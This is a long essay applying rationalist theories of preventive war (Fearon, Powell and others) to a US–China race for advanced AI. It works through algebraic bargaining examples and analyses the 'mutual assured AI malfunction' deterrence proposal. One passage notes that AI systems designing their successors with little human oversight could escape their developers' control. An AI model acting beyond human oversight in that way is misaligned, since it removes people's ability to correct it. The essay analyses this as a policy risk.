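# Commitment problems and preventive war in the race to advanced AI

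## Why states that prefer peace can still go to war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now than face that stronger rival later. Political scientists often explain such wars by a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but one side will later have reason to break the deal and nothing can force it to keep its word. The idea that shifts in power cause wars goes back to Thucydides, while the modern theory dates from the 1990s and uses simple algebra. Writers on AI policy have lately applied it to the United States and China. They worry that the first country to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, might gain so much power that the other would attack rather than wait.

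### Fearon's puzzle

Two states that go to war could have agreed beforehand to the division they end up with, and kept everything the war destroyed. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that an explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from making that agreement. He thought most explanations skip this step and only give reasons why a state might expect to gain from fighting.

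Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of taking the whole prize, and each loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4, so A's share can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which is called the bargaining range.

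More generally, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. A will refuse any share below p − c_A, and B will refuse any division that gives A more than p + c_B. The range between these limits is c_A + c_B wide, so as long as war is costly, there are divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

Even when power is unequal, there are peaceful divisions of the prize that both sides prefer to war. If A would win 80% of the time, the range of such divisions moves up, and A's share lies between 0.7 and 0.9. B gets little, but more than it would expect to get from a war. Peace is also possible when one side would gain by fighting, because the other side can offer it a larger share. If A holds only 0.3 of the prize while the odds are even, A does better by attacking than by keeping that share. But B would rather hand over another 0.15 than fight,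 and A then has no reason to attack.

This model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. A war that kills a million people means a large c_A if the dispute is over fishing rights, but a much smaller one if A thinks its survival is at stake. The bargaining range therefore narrows as the stakes grow, which matters a good deal when the prize is control of the future.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that one side would win, the leaders are not compulsive gamblers (he allows that Hitler may have been one), and the states can divide the prize. The third looks like the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon replied that states can usually pay each other in money or in concessions elsewhere, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that they could in principle draw lots. The political scientist Robert Powell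 went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that even when the prize cannot be split, both sides prefer some agreement to war but lack a way to make each other abide by it.

"Rational" here means only that a state ranks the possible outcomes consistently, draws sensible conclusions from the information it has, and picks the action with the best expected result. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor. That leaves out leaders who deceive themselves, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought both were important in practice but wanted to work out the simpler case first.

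Calling an attack rational in this sense does not imply approval, and a rational attack can still be a crime. A's calculation includes only the losses that A cares about, which may leave out deaths on the other side or in third countries.

### Two ways a deal can fail

Suppose each side is certain that it would win. War then looks worth 0.9 to both after the costs of fighting, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give 0.9 to each. But rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's odds. If they disagree, each must know something that the other does not, such as the quality of its troops, its war plan, or how much its people will put up with.

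States can't resolve their uncertainty about each other's strength and resolve just by talking, because each wants to avoid war but also wants the larger part of the bargaining range, and may get it by exaggerating. The other side knows this and discounts what it hears. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

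A state sometimes has reason to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Explaining why might have won Japan concessions, but it would also have revealed the plan on which his estimate depended. States in this position fall back on costly signals, which are acts, such as mobilising an army, that other states can believe because a bluffing state would be less willing to take them. Fearon noted that the signals that best separate resolute states from bluffers are often those that create a real risk of war.

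Now suppose both sides know the odds, the costs and each other's aims. The odds are even today, but both know that by next year the chance of winning will have risen to 80% for A, the rising state, and fallen to 20% for B, the declining state. B's share in next year's bargaining range will be between 0.1 and 0.3 of the prize. A would gladly promise B half permanently to avoid a war while A is still weak. But both can foresee that next year A will be able to demand more, and B will do better to concede than to fight.

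If the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, B can expect 0.4 from fighting today but at best 0.3 in the future if it waits, so it may well fight. A can try to prevent this by conceding more today, while B is still strong. Whether that is enough depends on how large and how fast the shift in power is, and Powell later worked out the exact condition.

Neither state here is lying, mistaken or especially greedy. B need not expect A ever to attack it. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". B also has a commitment problem of its own. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than giving way, A's new strength would not help A in bargaining, and B would have no reason to attack now. But B cannot make that promise credible either.

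Fearon's main example is again 1914. Russia's army was growing, and leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its support for the Slavs could break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in return for being left alone, but in Fearon's view no one could have enforced such a promise, so there was no point in proposing it. He did not conclude that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk that it would not. The commitment problem and the bluffing problem worked together in this case, as they probably often do.

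In theory, the rising state can avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interpreted the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

Early formal work on war focused on secrets and bluffing. Powell objected that if secrecy is the only obstacle to a deal, a fully informed state should always prefer to appease its opponent, however large the concessions, because peace avoids the losses of war. Britain in 1939 does not fit this pattern, because the more its leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing they were to satisfy them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a man who really meant to annex land in the East.

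Powell's other complaint is that uncertainty does not explain long wars well. According to figures from Fearon's later work, cited in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, about a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and after a few years of fighting each side knows the other quite well. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Powell describes the turn toward commitment problems as a research "bet", and he accepts that uncertainty may play a large part in starting a war that something else then prolongs.

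### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

People often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" as if they meant the same thing. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike.

Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a fair gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The same problem arises in the even contest with costs of 0.1 if whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to either side, and no split of the prize gives both of them 0.55. Every split therefore leaves at least one side better off attacking first, so the two can't rely on each other to respect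 it.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every settlement both sides would prefer to war. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought a first-strike advantage probably just narrows the range of such settlements, which makes other problems harder to solve. Preventive motives seemed to him more common and more important, and he quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war".

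A state that bombs a rival's missiles as crews fuel them is acting pre-emptively. A state that destroys a data centre where a rival is training a powerful AI model is acting preventively if it fears what that model would make possible in a year or two. Reassurance about the rival's plans for this week might avert the first attack, but it would not address the longer-term fear behind the second.

### The race to build advanced AI

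The United States and China matter most, though private companies do most of the building. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest American models, and the better-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Americans are ahead by "several months or more", according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview with the Associated Press (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

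*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a theory about states can apply to a contest between companies because governments can buy what companies make. It notes that the US government has already awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also assume that companies and governments have closer ties than they do. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo's victories over the best human players of the board game Go as a sign of American state power, although AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a Google-owned company based in Britain.

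It is less clear whether both governments are running the same race. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level ability. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim instead to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That could change if Beijing came to believe that the first country to build it would dominate all others.

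A lead of a few months is more frightening in AI than in most industries because AI may speed up AI research. Better systems would help to design still better ones, in a cycle that some researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues see its early stages in the work that AI coding agents already do for developers. Two laboratories might progress at the same pace, with one six months behind the other. If the leader then builds a system that triples the speed of its research, it will do as much work as would have taken eighteen months at the old pace before the follower builds the same system. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled, and it keeps growing if each new system speeds up research again.

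*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who concluded that after an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive." Sceptics, among whom Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon himself, reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so large that it can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A new weapon that rivals copy within three years would not qualify because the lead would not last, and neither would a permanent edge in manufacturing, because it would not let the state impose its will on all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very advanced AI might give a country this advantage over a rival with today's systems but not over one only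 slightly behind. They think it would take a sudden lead large enough to undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they point out that a preventive attack requires only that the other side believe in it.

If American developers were the first to achieve self-accelerating research, the United States would be the rising state in the theory's terms, even though it is already ahead, and China would be the declining one. If Chinese developers got there first, the roles would be reversed. The declining state could respond with anything from sabotage, such as a cyberattack on the rival's project, to missile strikes on its data centres. It might have no objection to the rival's present conduct and no wish for war, but it would have no assurance about how the rival would behave after winning. This raises the question of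 whether expecting a decisive strategic advantage makes preventive action rational even when every state involved would prefer peace.

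## When a fast shift in power makes war unavoidable in theory

Sometimes even the largest concession a rising state can make while it is still weak is too small to prevent war, and simple algebra shows when this happens.

### The most that peace can offer

As before, A is the rising state and B the declining one. They now divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a territory, rather than a single prize. Both states value later income less, and each period of delay multiplies its value by the discount factor d. If d = 0.9, next year's prize is worth 0.9 today and the following year's is worth 0.81. The endless stream of prizes, starting with this year's, is worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10.

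If the two states fight, the winner takes the prize in every period from then on. The war costs A a one-off amount c_A and costs B c_B. B would win a war today with probability p_1, but from next period on its chance will be only p_2, and both states know this. To B, fighting today is therefore worth

p_1/(1 − d) − c_B

To find the most that B could get from peace, suppose A makes the largest concession it can. It can give up this period's whole prize, worth 1. It can also promise B a share of later prizes, but from next period A will be able to fight instead of keeping its promise, and a war will then be worth (1 − p_2)/(1 − d) − c_A to it. A won't keep any promise that leaves it with less than that. Since the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), this leaves at most p_2/(1 − d) + c_A for B. B has to wait a period for it, so today it is worth d times as much. Altogether, peace can give B no more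 than

1 + d[p_2/(1 − d) + c_A]

If fighting is worth more than this, B will attack, and no promise that A would keep can prevent it. If fighting is worth less, peace is possible, but the two may still go to war for another reason, such as a failed bluff.

Suppose d is 0.9, war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and B's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. After the shift, A could expect 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 from a war, which leaves at most 1.5 for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to B, so B attacks. If A could commit to a permanent equal split, each state would get 5 instead of the 4 it can expect from war.

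If B's chance falls only to 0.4, peace can give it as much as 1 + 0.9 × (4 + 1) = 5.5, well above 4, so a deal is possible. No deal is possible if B's chance falls below about 0.23.

Higher war costs also make peace easier. If war costs each side 2, the large fall to 0.05 no longer forces B to fight, because an attack is worth 3 to B and it can get up to 3.25 from peace. Higher costs make attacking today less attractive to B and weaken A's threat to fight later, which leaves more for B in the future.

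When the costs of war come all at once, patience instead makes war more likely. With d = 0.99, the stream of prizes is worth 100 rather than 10, so a war cost of 1 to each side is small by comparison. Even the small fall from 0.5 to 0.4 then leads to war, since fighting is worth 49 and peace at most 41.59. A state that believes the distant future is at stake may therefore attack in response to a shift that a more short-sighted state would accept.

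In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage version of this game in a laboratory. In each stage, the rising side made an offer, and the declining side either accepted it or fought. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. They fought almost none when fighting was very costly and the first offer was large enough. Because the players weren't responsible for a country, the experiment is better evidence that people understand these incentives than that governments act on them.

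### Slow shifts and fast ones

Suppose B's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but in nine steps of 0.05. B could take the whole prize this period and go to war in the next, when its chance would still be 0.45. That would be worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 4.15, slightly more than the 4 it gets from fighting at once. B therefore has no need to attack immediately, even if it doesn't trust A beyond the end of the period.

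A can avoid war without giving up everything. If it gives B 0.85 of the prize in the first period, 0.80 in the second and steadily less after that, B never does better by fighting. A shift counts as fast here if A can give B little before the shift is complete. In the sudden case, A has only one period's prize to give while it is weak, compared with nine in the gradual case.

A could give B more if it could borrow against its future. In the sudden shift, B needs another 1.65 for peace to be as good as war, and A's future after the shift is worth at least 7.65 in today's terms. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang argue in *War with Sovereign Debt* that the usual model leaves out most of what a rising state could pay. In their example, a state whose chance of winning a war will be 50% after the shift has a future worth about nine times the current year's prize. A may also repay lenders even when it would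 break a promise to B, because a state that defaults can lose access to credit.

In Krainin and colleagues' model, borrowing prevents some wars but not all. Lenders charge interest, and they may lose their money if the borrower fails to rise as expected. They are therefore least willing to lend against an unlikely but extreme gain in power. The paper's example is a nuclear weapons programme. Of two shifts with the same expected size, the less likely and more extreme one is more dangerous.

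A slow shift can still cause war if it goes on long enough, as Krainin (2015) showed. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and then to 0.6, again with d = 0.9 and costs of 1. Neither fall alone would force B to fight. If the shift stopped at 0.75, peace could give B up to 8.65, against 8 from fighting. But with both falls coming, the most B can get from peace is the whole prize for two periods, worth 1.9, and then a share worth 7 from then on, or 5.67 today. That totals 7.57, less than the 8 from fighting, so B attacks now.

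Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If B's chance of winning stays at 0.5 for one more period before it falls to 0.05, both states know that war is coming but have no reason to fight yet. They can share this period's prize, with B taking anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and fight in the next period. An observer who saw only the peaceful period could easily conclude that the shift was harmless.

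### A lead that will not last

The declining state can be the stronger one. Suppose B would win a war today with probability 0.95 but expects A to catch up and make the odds even next period. Fighting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 to B. The most it can get from peace is 1 + 0.9 × (5 + 1) = 6.4, so B attacks now.

When B's chance of winning a war starts at 0.95, war becomes unavoidable if that chance drops below about 0.73. That is a fall of 22 points, compared with 27 points when the odds start even. A smaller fall is enough because a state that already expects to win almost everything by fighting gains little when its rival gives up the whole of this period's prize.

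In the AI race, both the leading state and the trailing one could therefore have a motive for preventive war. The United States might attack, or use its advantage to dictate terms, if it built advanced AI first but expected Chinese developers to copy it within a year.

### One condition for several kinds of war

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same calculation behind several other conflicts. Each side has a fallback, which is the amount it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In the example, this is what it expects to gain from war. The surplus is what is left of the whole stream after both sides have received their fallbacks. Conflict becomes unavoidable when one side's fallback grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus.

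Suppose B's chance of winning suddenly falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Each state's fallback is 4 today, so the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. A's fallback will rise to 8.5 next period, which is worth 7.65 now, or 3.65 more than its fallback today. That gain exceeds the surplus, so war follows. If B's chance falls only to 0.4, A's fallback gains just 0.5, and the surplus is large enough to compensate B.

Powell proved this for any two sides who divide a stream of benefits, can't commit to future divisions, and can each secure a share by force or some other wasteful means. If the shift is random, the result depends on its expected size. In work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, a rich elite can overthrow a democratic government at little loss to itself during an economic crisis. The poor majority would promise years of low taxes to prevent a coup, but once the crisis and the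 threat have passed, it has no reason to keep taxes low. Fearon explains some long civil wars in a similar way. Rebels fight while a government is briefly weak because they expect it to take back its concessions when it recovers.

The same logic can apply without violence. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo argued that a party that rarely wins elections will use its time in office to lock in its policies, even if that makes them rigid. He found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto (which lets a governor strike single items from a budget) when they were politically weak. Powell thinks the direct evidence for his mechanism is strongest in this setting.

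The shifts in military power from uneven economic growth seemed to him too small to cause wars in this way, though he admitted that realistic numbers are hard to find for such a simple model. A preventive war of this kind would therefore need something that shifts power much faster than ordinary growth does, such as a decisive new weapon.

In his 2006 article, Powell used the condition to connect three causes of war that Fearon had listed separately. In the article's model, fighting permanently destroys a fraction k of the prize. If the states are patient enough, war becomes unavoidable when B's chance of winning falls by more than k/(1 − k). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, B's chance has to fall by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half the prize or more, B's chance would have to fall by more than 1, which is impossible, so no shift in the odds can make war unavoidable.

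First-strike advantages, like those of the two gunslingers, lead to the same threshold. A state that talks instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power, although neither army has changed. War becomes unavoidable when a state's chance of winning is more than k/(1 − k) higher if it attacks first than if its opponent does.

States also bargain over things that bring military strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Fearon showed that a state will still concede rather than fight if power changes smoothly with territory, because the other side takes one slice at a time, each just small enough that giving way is no worse than fighting. War becomes unavoidable only if some concession abruptly changes the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass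 might. Powell found that the jump has to exceed k/(1 − k) if the state giving ground makes the offers, though a smaller one can be enough if its opponent makes them.

Powell also described a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. States have to pay for the forces that deter an attack, and a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ready for the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought deterrence would work but worried about its cost. A long and expensive AI race could create the same temptation even if neither side expected to win the race.

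### When states choose to become stronger

So far A has grown stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If B can see everything A does, they argue, the threat of preventive war deters A from making such an investment. In the example, an equal split is worth 5 to A. If A openly starts a programme that would raise its chance of winning to 0.95, B will attack before the programme is complete. A can then expect only 4, minus what it has spent on the programme, so it does better not to start.

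But A may be able to hide the programme. If A finishes it in secret, A's position will be worth at least 8.5, and B knows that A is tempted. When B decides whether to attack now, peace is worth 5 to B if A is building nothing. If A is building in secret, B gets its usual half of this period's prize and at most 1.5 from next period, which together are worth at most 1.85 in today's terms. Fighting is worth 4 to B. B therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is more than about one in three.

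B may attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this danger with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AI project is also an investment that a state or company chooses to make, and a rival may struggle to tell from outside how far the project has got. The rival might then attack because it wrongly believes a breakthrough has happened.

If A can choose how strong to become, it can also choose to stop short. In the example, it would only need to leave B a 24% chance of winning. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that, in its model, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. Chadefaux notes that states do sometimes limit themselves, by creating demilitarised zones or giving up armament programmes. On this account, war happens only when something makes such a negotiation impossible or not worthwhile.

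Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, note that many rapid shifts pass peacefully. They add the cost of arming to one of Powell's models and find that, in cases where earlier work predicted war, the two states can reach a "grand bargain" that stops the shift. The declining state's threat to fight helps sustain the bargain. The cost of arming can also make a slow shift more dangerous, because the declining state must compensate its rival for that expense, and over many years this can cost more than a war.

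### Why the fighting would stop

If a commitment problem causes a war, fighting should solve it, since otherwise the two sides could not make peace afterwards. In the models above, war solves the problem by eliminating one side. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory.

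In their own model, a war consists of many battles, and the two sides can make a deal before each one. Either side can break the deal by attacking after the other has stopped fighting, so peace lasts only if each can threaten enough harm to deter such an attack. Early in the war this threat is too weak, because a surprise attacker could win so much. Each battle destroys some of what there is to win, until a surprise attack is no longer worth the risk.

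A threat to fight to the end would be the best deterrent, but neither side believes it, because both would rather make peace at the next opportunity. The prospect of an early peace therefore prolongs the war. In one example, each side has resources of 30 and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18% chance that one of them collapses. If they believed each other's threats to fight to the end, they could make peace after five battles. Because they don't, they fight twelve, which destroys a total of 24, twice the value of the prize. Splitting the prize equally then leaves each side with 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by surrendering the whole prize at the start.

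The example shows how a commitment problem can lead to a war that ends in a deal, but it doesn't explain why so many wars end that way. With an 18% chance of collapse in each battle, both sides would survive twelve battles less than one time in ten. The power shift in this model also comes from surprise attack rather than a lasting rise in one side's strength, although Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that the lesson is more general.

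### What the model leaves out

Like Fearon's model, the derivation treats each state as a single actor. Powell shows how rivalry between factions inside one state can prevent a deal. Suppose each state is equally likely to win a war, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. A unified state would accept any share above 0.45. Now suppose one state's ruling faction keeps 80% of what the state has and its domestic opponents get 20%. The faction has a 50% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. It will then refuse any share below about 0.67, while the other state will not concede more than 0.55. The two states go to war, although no power has shifted between them, because the faction's opponents can't commit to giving it a larger share if it loses office.

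The assumption that the winner takes everything for good makes war look more attractive than it often is. If B strikes A's laboratories or data centres, B may only gain time. Suppose that, in the case of the sudden shift, victory gave B the whole prize for just three periods, after which A's rise resumed. Fighting would then be worth about 0.9 to B rather than 4. Peace could still give B up to 2.35, so B would no longer have to attack.

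B also has an option between open war and doing nothing. Schram, in *When Deterrence Fails*, adds "hassling", low-level operations that slow a rival's growth, which would include much of what AI writers call sabotage. In Schram's model, being good at hassling can even leave a state worse off, because the rising state doesn't know how much hassling to expect and may respond in ways that hurt them both.

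The derivation also assumes that both states know when power will shift and by how much. Real leaders can't be sure that a rival will rise at all, and they may disagree about which side is rising. If U.S. leaders expect their lead in AI to fade while Chinese leaders expect it to become permanent, each side will see itself as the declining state and may have a reason to attack first.

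## The view that expected AI dominance makes preventive action rational

Some writers on AI strategy think a state would have good reason to sabotage a rival's AI project, or even bomb its data centres, if it expected that project to give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is the best-known statement of this view. They expect great powers to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want to use those threats to deter every state from seeking dominance.

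### From a lead in AI to a reason to attack

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think it could quickly develop much better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They put more weight on the speed of invention than on any one of these, since a state that always fields the next weapon first can keep its lead. Such a state might even be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.

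A small lead could grow this large through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Leading companies are planning for this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." The companies may be wrong, but Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a government can stake its survival on their being wrong.

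Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to anticipate the danger. Security at most AI companies is poor enough for a capable intelligence service to break in, and such services spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. American security analysts already discuss these scenarios, so Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts do too.

The next step in the argument is the commitment problem. They write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The promise might be sincere, but a country that no rival could any longer punish would be free to change its mind. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney likewise finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it gains superintelligence that would bind it afterwards.

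In the previous section's model, this leaves the declining state very little to gain by waiting. Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.9 and war costs each side 1, but that B's chance of winning is about to fall to zero. Peace can then give B this year's whole prize and, from next year, only what A would concede to avoid the cost of defeating it. Together these are worth 1.9, so B does better to attack if its chance of winning today is above 29%. If A could later defeat B at no cost, that threshold would fall to 20%.

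A state could therefore find an attack rational even if the attack would probably fail. This reasoning applies most to a state that has strong forces now, has little hope of catching up in AI, and believes its nuclear deterrent is about to stop working. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. As before, the calculation assumes that winning would stop the rival permanently.

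Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that lets AI systems design their successors with little human oversight may lose control of the result, endangering its allies as well as its enemies. This gives other states a motive for preventive action even if they trust its intentions, because a government can't keep a promise to use superintelligence kindly if it can't control it. But the danger also threatens the state that is ahead, so both sides have a reason to stop. That makes a joint halt easier to agree on, provided each can check that the other has stopped.

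### How likely each step is

Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and that China has to decide whether to act, although the same reasoning would apply with the roles reversed. He breaks the argument into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it hold:

- China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power.
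- China will respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The product of these estimates is about 25%. They are one analyst's judgement, but they show where he thinks the argument is weak. Delaney barely doubts that China would distrust American promises, the step a reader of Fearon might expect to be weak. He is less sure that Chinese leaders would believe in AI dominance, and that they would dare to act if they did.

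Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report how a training run is going, but not what an unprecedented technology will do to the balance of power. The pace of progress also matters, because China may notice too late if AI improves too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to be dangerous if AI improves too slowly. He thinks this progress will most likely take months to years, which would give China time to react.

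China might hold back because it feared escalation, particularly if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate. It might also expect to catch up, or to steal the finished model. Physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are so far outside normal practice that Chinese leaders might not rethink their policy in time. But Delaney says most states put their own survival in power above everything else and will take large risks to preserve it.

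He also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A decisive advantage means the United States would almost certainly get its way against China in the end, while an overwhelming one means it could do so while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, a confrontation might still put American cities at risk or take resources away from a booming economy, so Washington could have reason to leave China alone even if it had not promised to. In the model, this is the difference between the two thresholds of 29% and 20%. The distinction matters less than one might hope, because in both cases the declining state gets only what the winner finds convenient to give.

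Whether the United States would back down depends partly on what China offered. If China attacked American projects while continuing its own, Washington would probably escalate. If China offered to limit its own AI as well, both could slow down together, and Delaney thinks most Americans would prefer this to a nuclear war over AI dominance. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness, or think the threat was a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

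Delaney doesn't say so, but his probabilities also imply that a direct confrontation between two nuclear powers is only somewhat less likely than successful deterrence. They put the chance that China expects disempowerment and then attacks effectively at 42%. In three-fifths of those cases the United States backs down, which gives the 25% chance of successful deterrence. In the rest, about 17% of the total, China has seriously damaged American AI and the United States refuses to yield.

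The estimates also depend on each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If Washington expects an attack that it would have to accept, it may never race, or at least not openly.

### A threat in place of a promise

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Under MAIM, each great power keeps the ability to disrupt the others' AI projects and makes clear that it would do so if one of them tried to build superintelligence alone. China would not need to trust the United States to show restraint after winning the race, because China could stop it from winning.

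A state making this threat would first spy on its rival to learn how far the rival's project has got. If the project looks dangerous, the state can interfere covertly, for instance with a cyberattack that spoils a training run. If that doesn't work, it can do physical damage. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions, each of which he thinks much less likely than the one before: cyberattacks, hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables or damaging grid connections, repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear explosions, including one high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States.

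Hendrycks and Khoja believe such threats are credible because AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile. Whether leaders would think an attack worth the risk depends partly on how much delay sabotage could cause, which is disputed.

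MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it pre-emption because they regard an attempt to gain total dominance as an imminent threat in itself, and possibly an act of war. In the usual terminology it is mostly prevention, because the rival with the AI project isn't about to strike. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND have objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that the state threatening sabotage is defending itself.

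They propose several measures to keep the system stable. States would agree on a ladder of responses, so that a cyberattack didn't come as a surprise or look like the opening of a war. They would discuss which kinds of AI development they found intolerable, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways a rival could take for preparation to break out. Over time they would add inspections and ways to verify where advanced chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead to such agreements, since states will not open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason.

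Delaney points out that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not give AI companies the strongest possible cybersecurity. Strong security would keep out a rival's spies and hackers, leaving missiles as its main option. But weak security would also let others steal the models, including groups that no threat of sabotage could deter.

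He also distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from arguing that they should. Someone who thinks AI developers need years more to learn how to control superintelligence may welcome an enforced delay, even at some risk of war. Someone who fears nuclear war above all, or who would rather see the United States win than share the future with China, will instead want protected data centres and a firm promise to retaliate against sabotage. If Washington adopts that policy while Beijing prepares for sabotage, each side's precautions give the other more reason to be afraid.

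### Whether the threat solves the commitment problem

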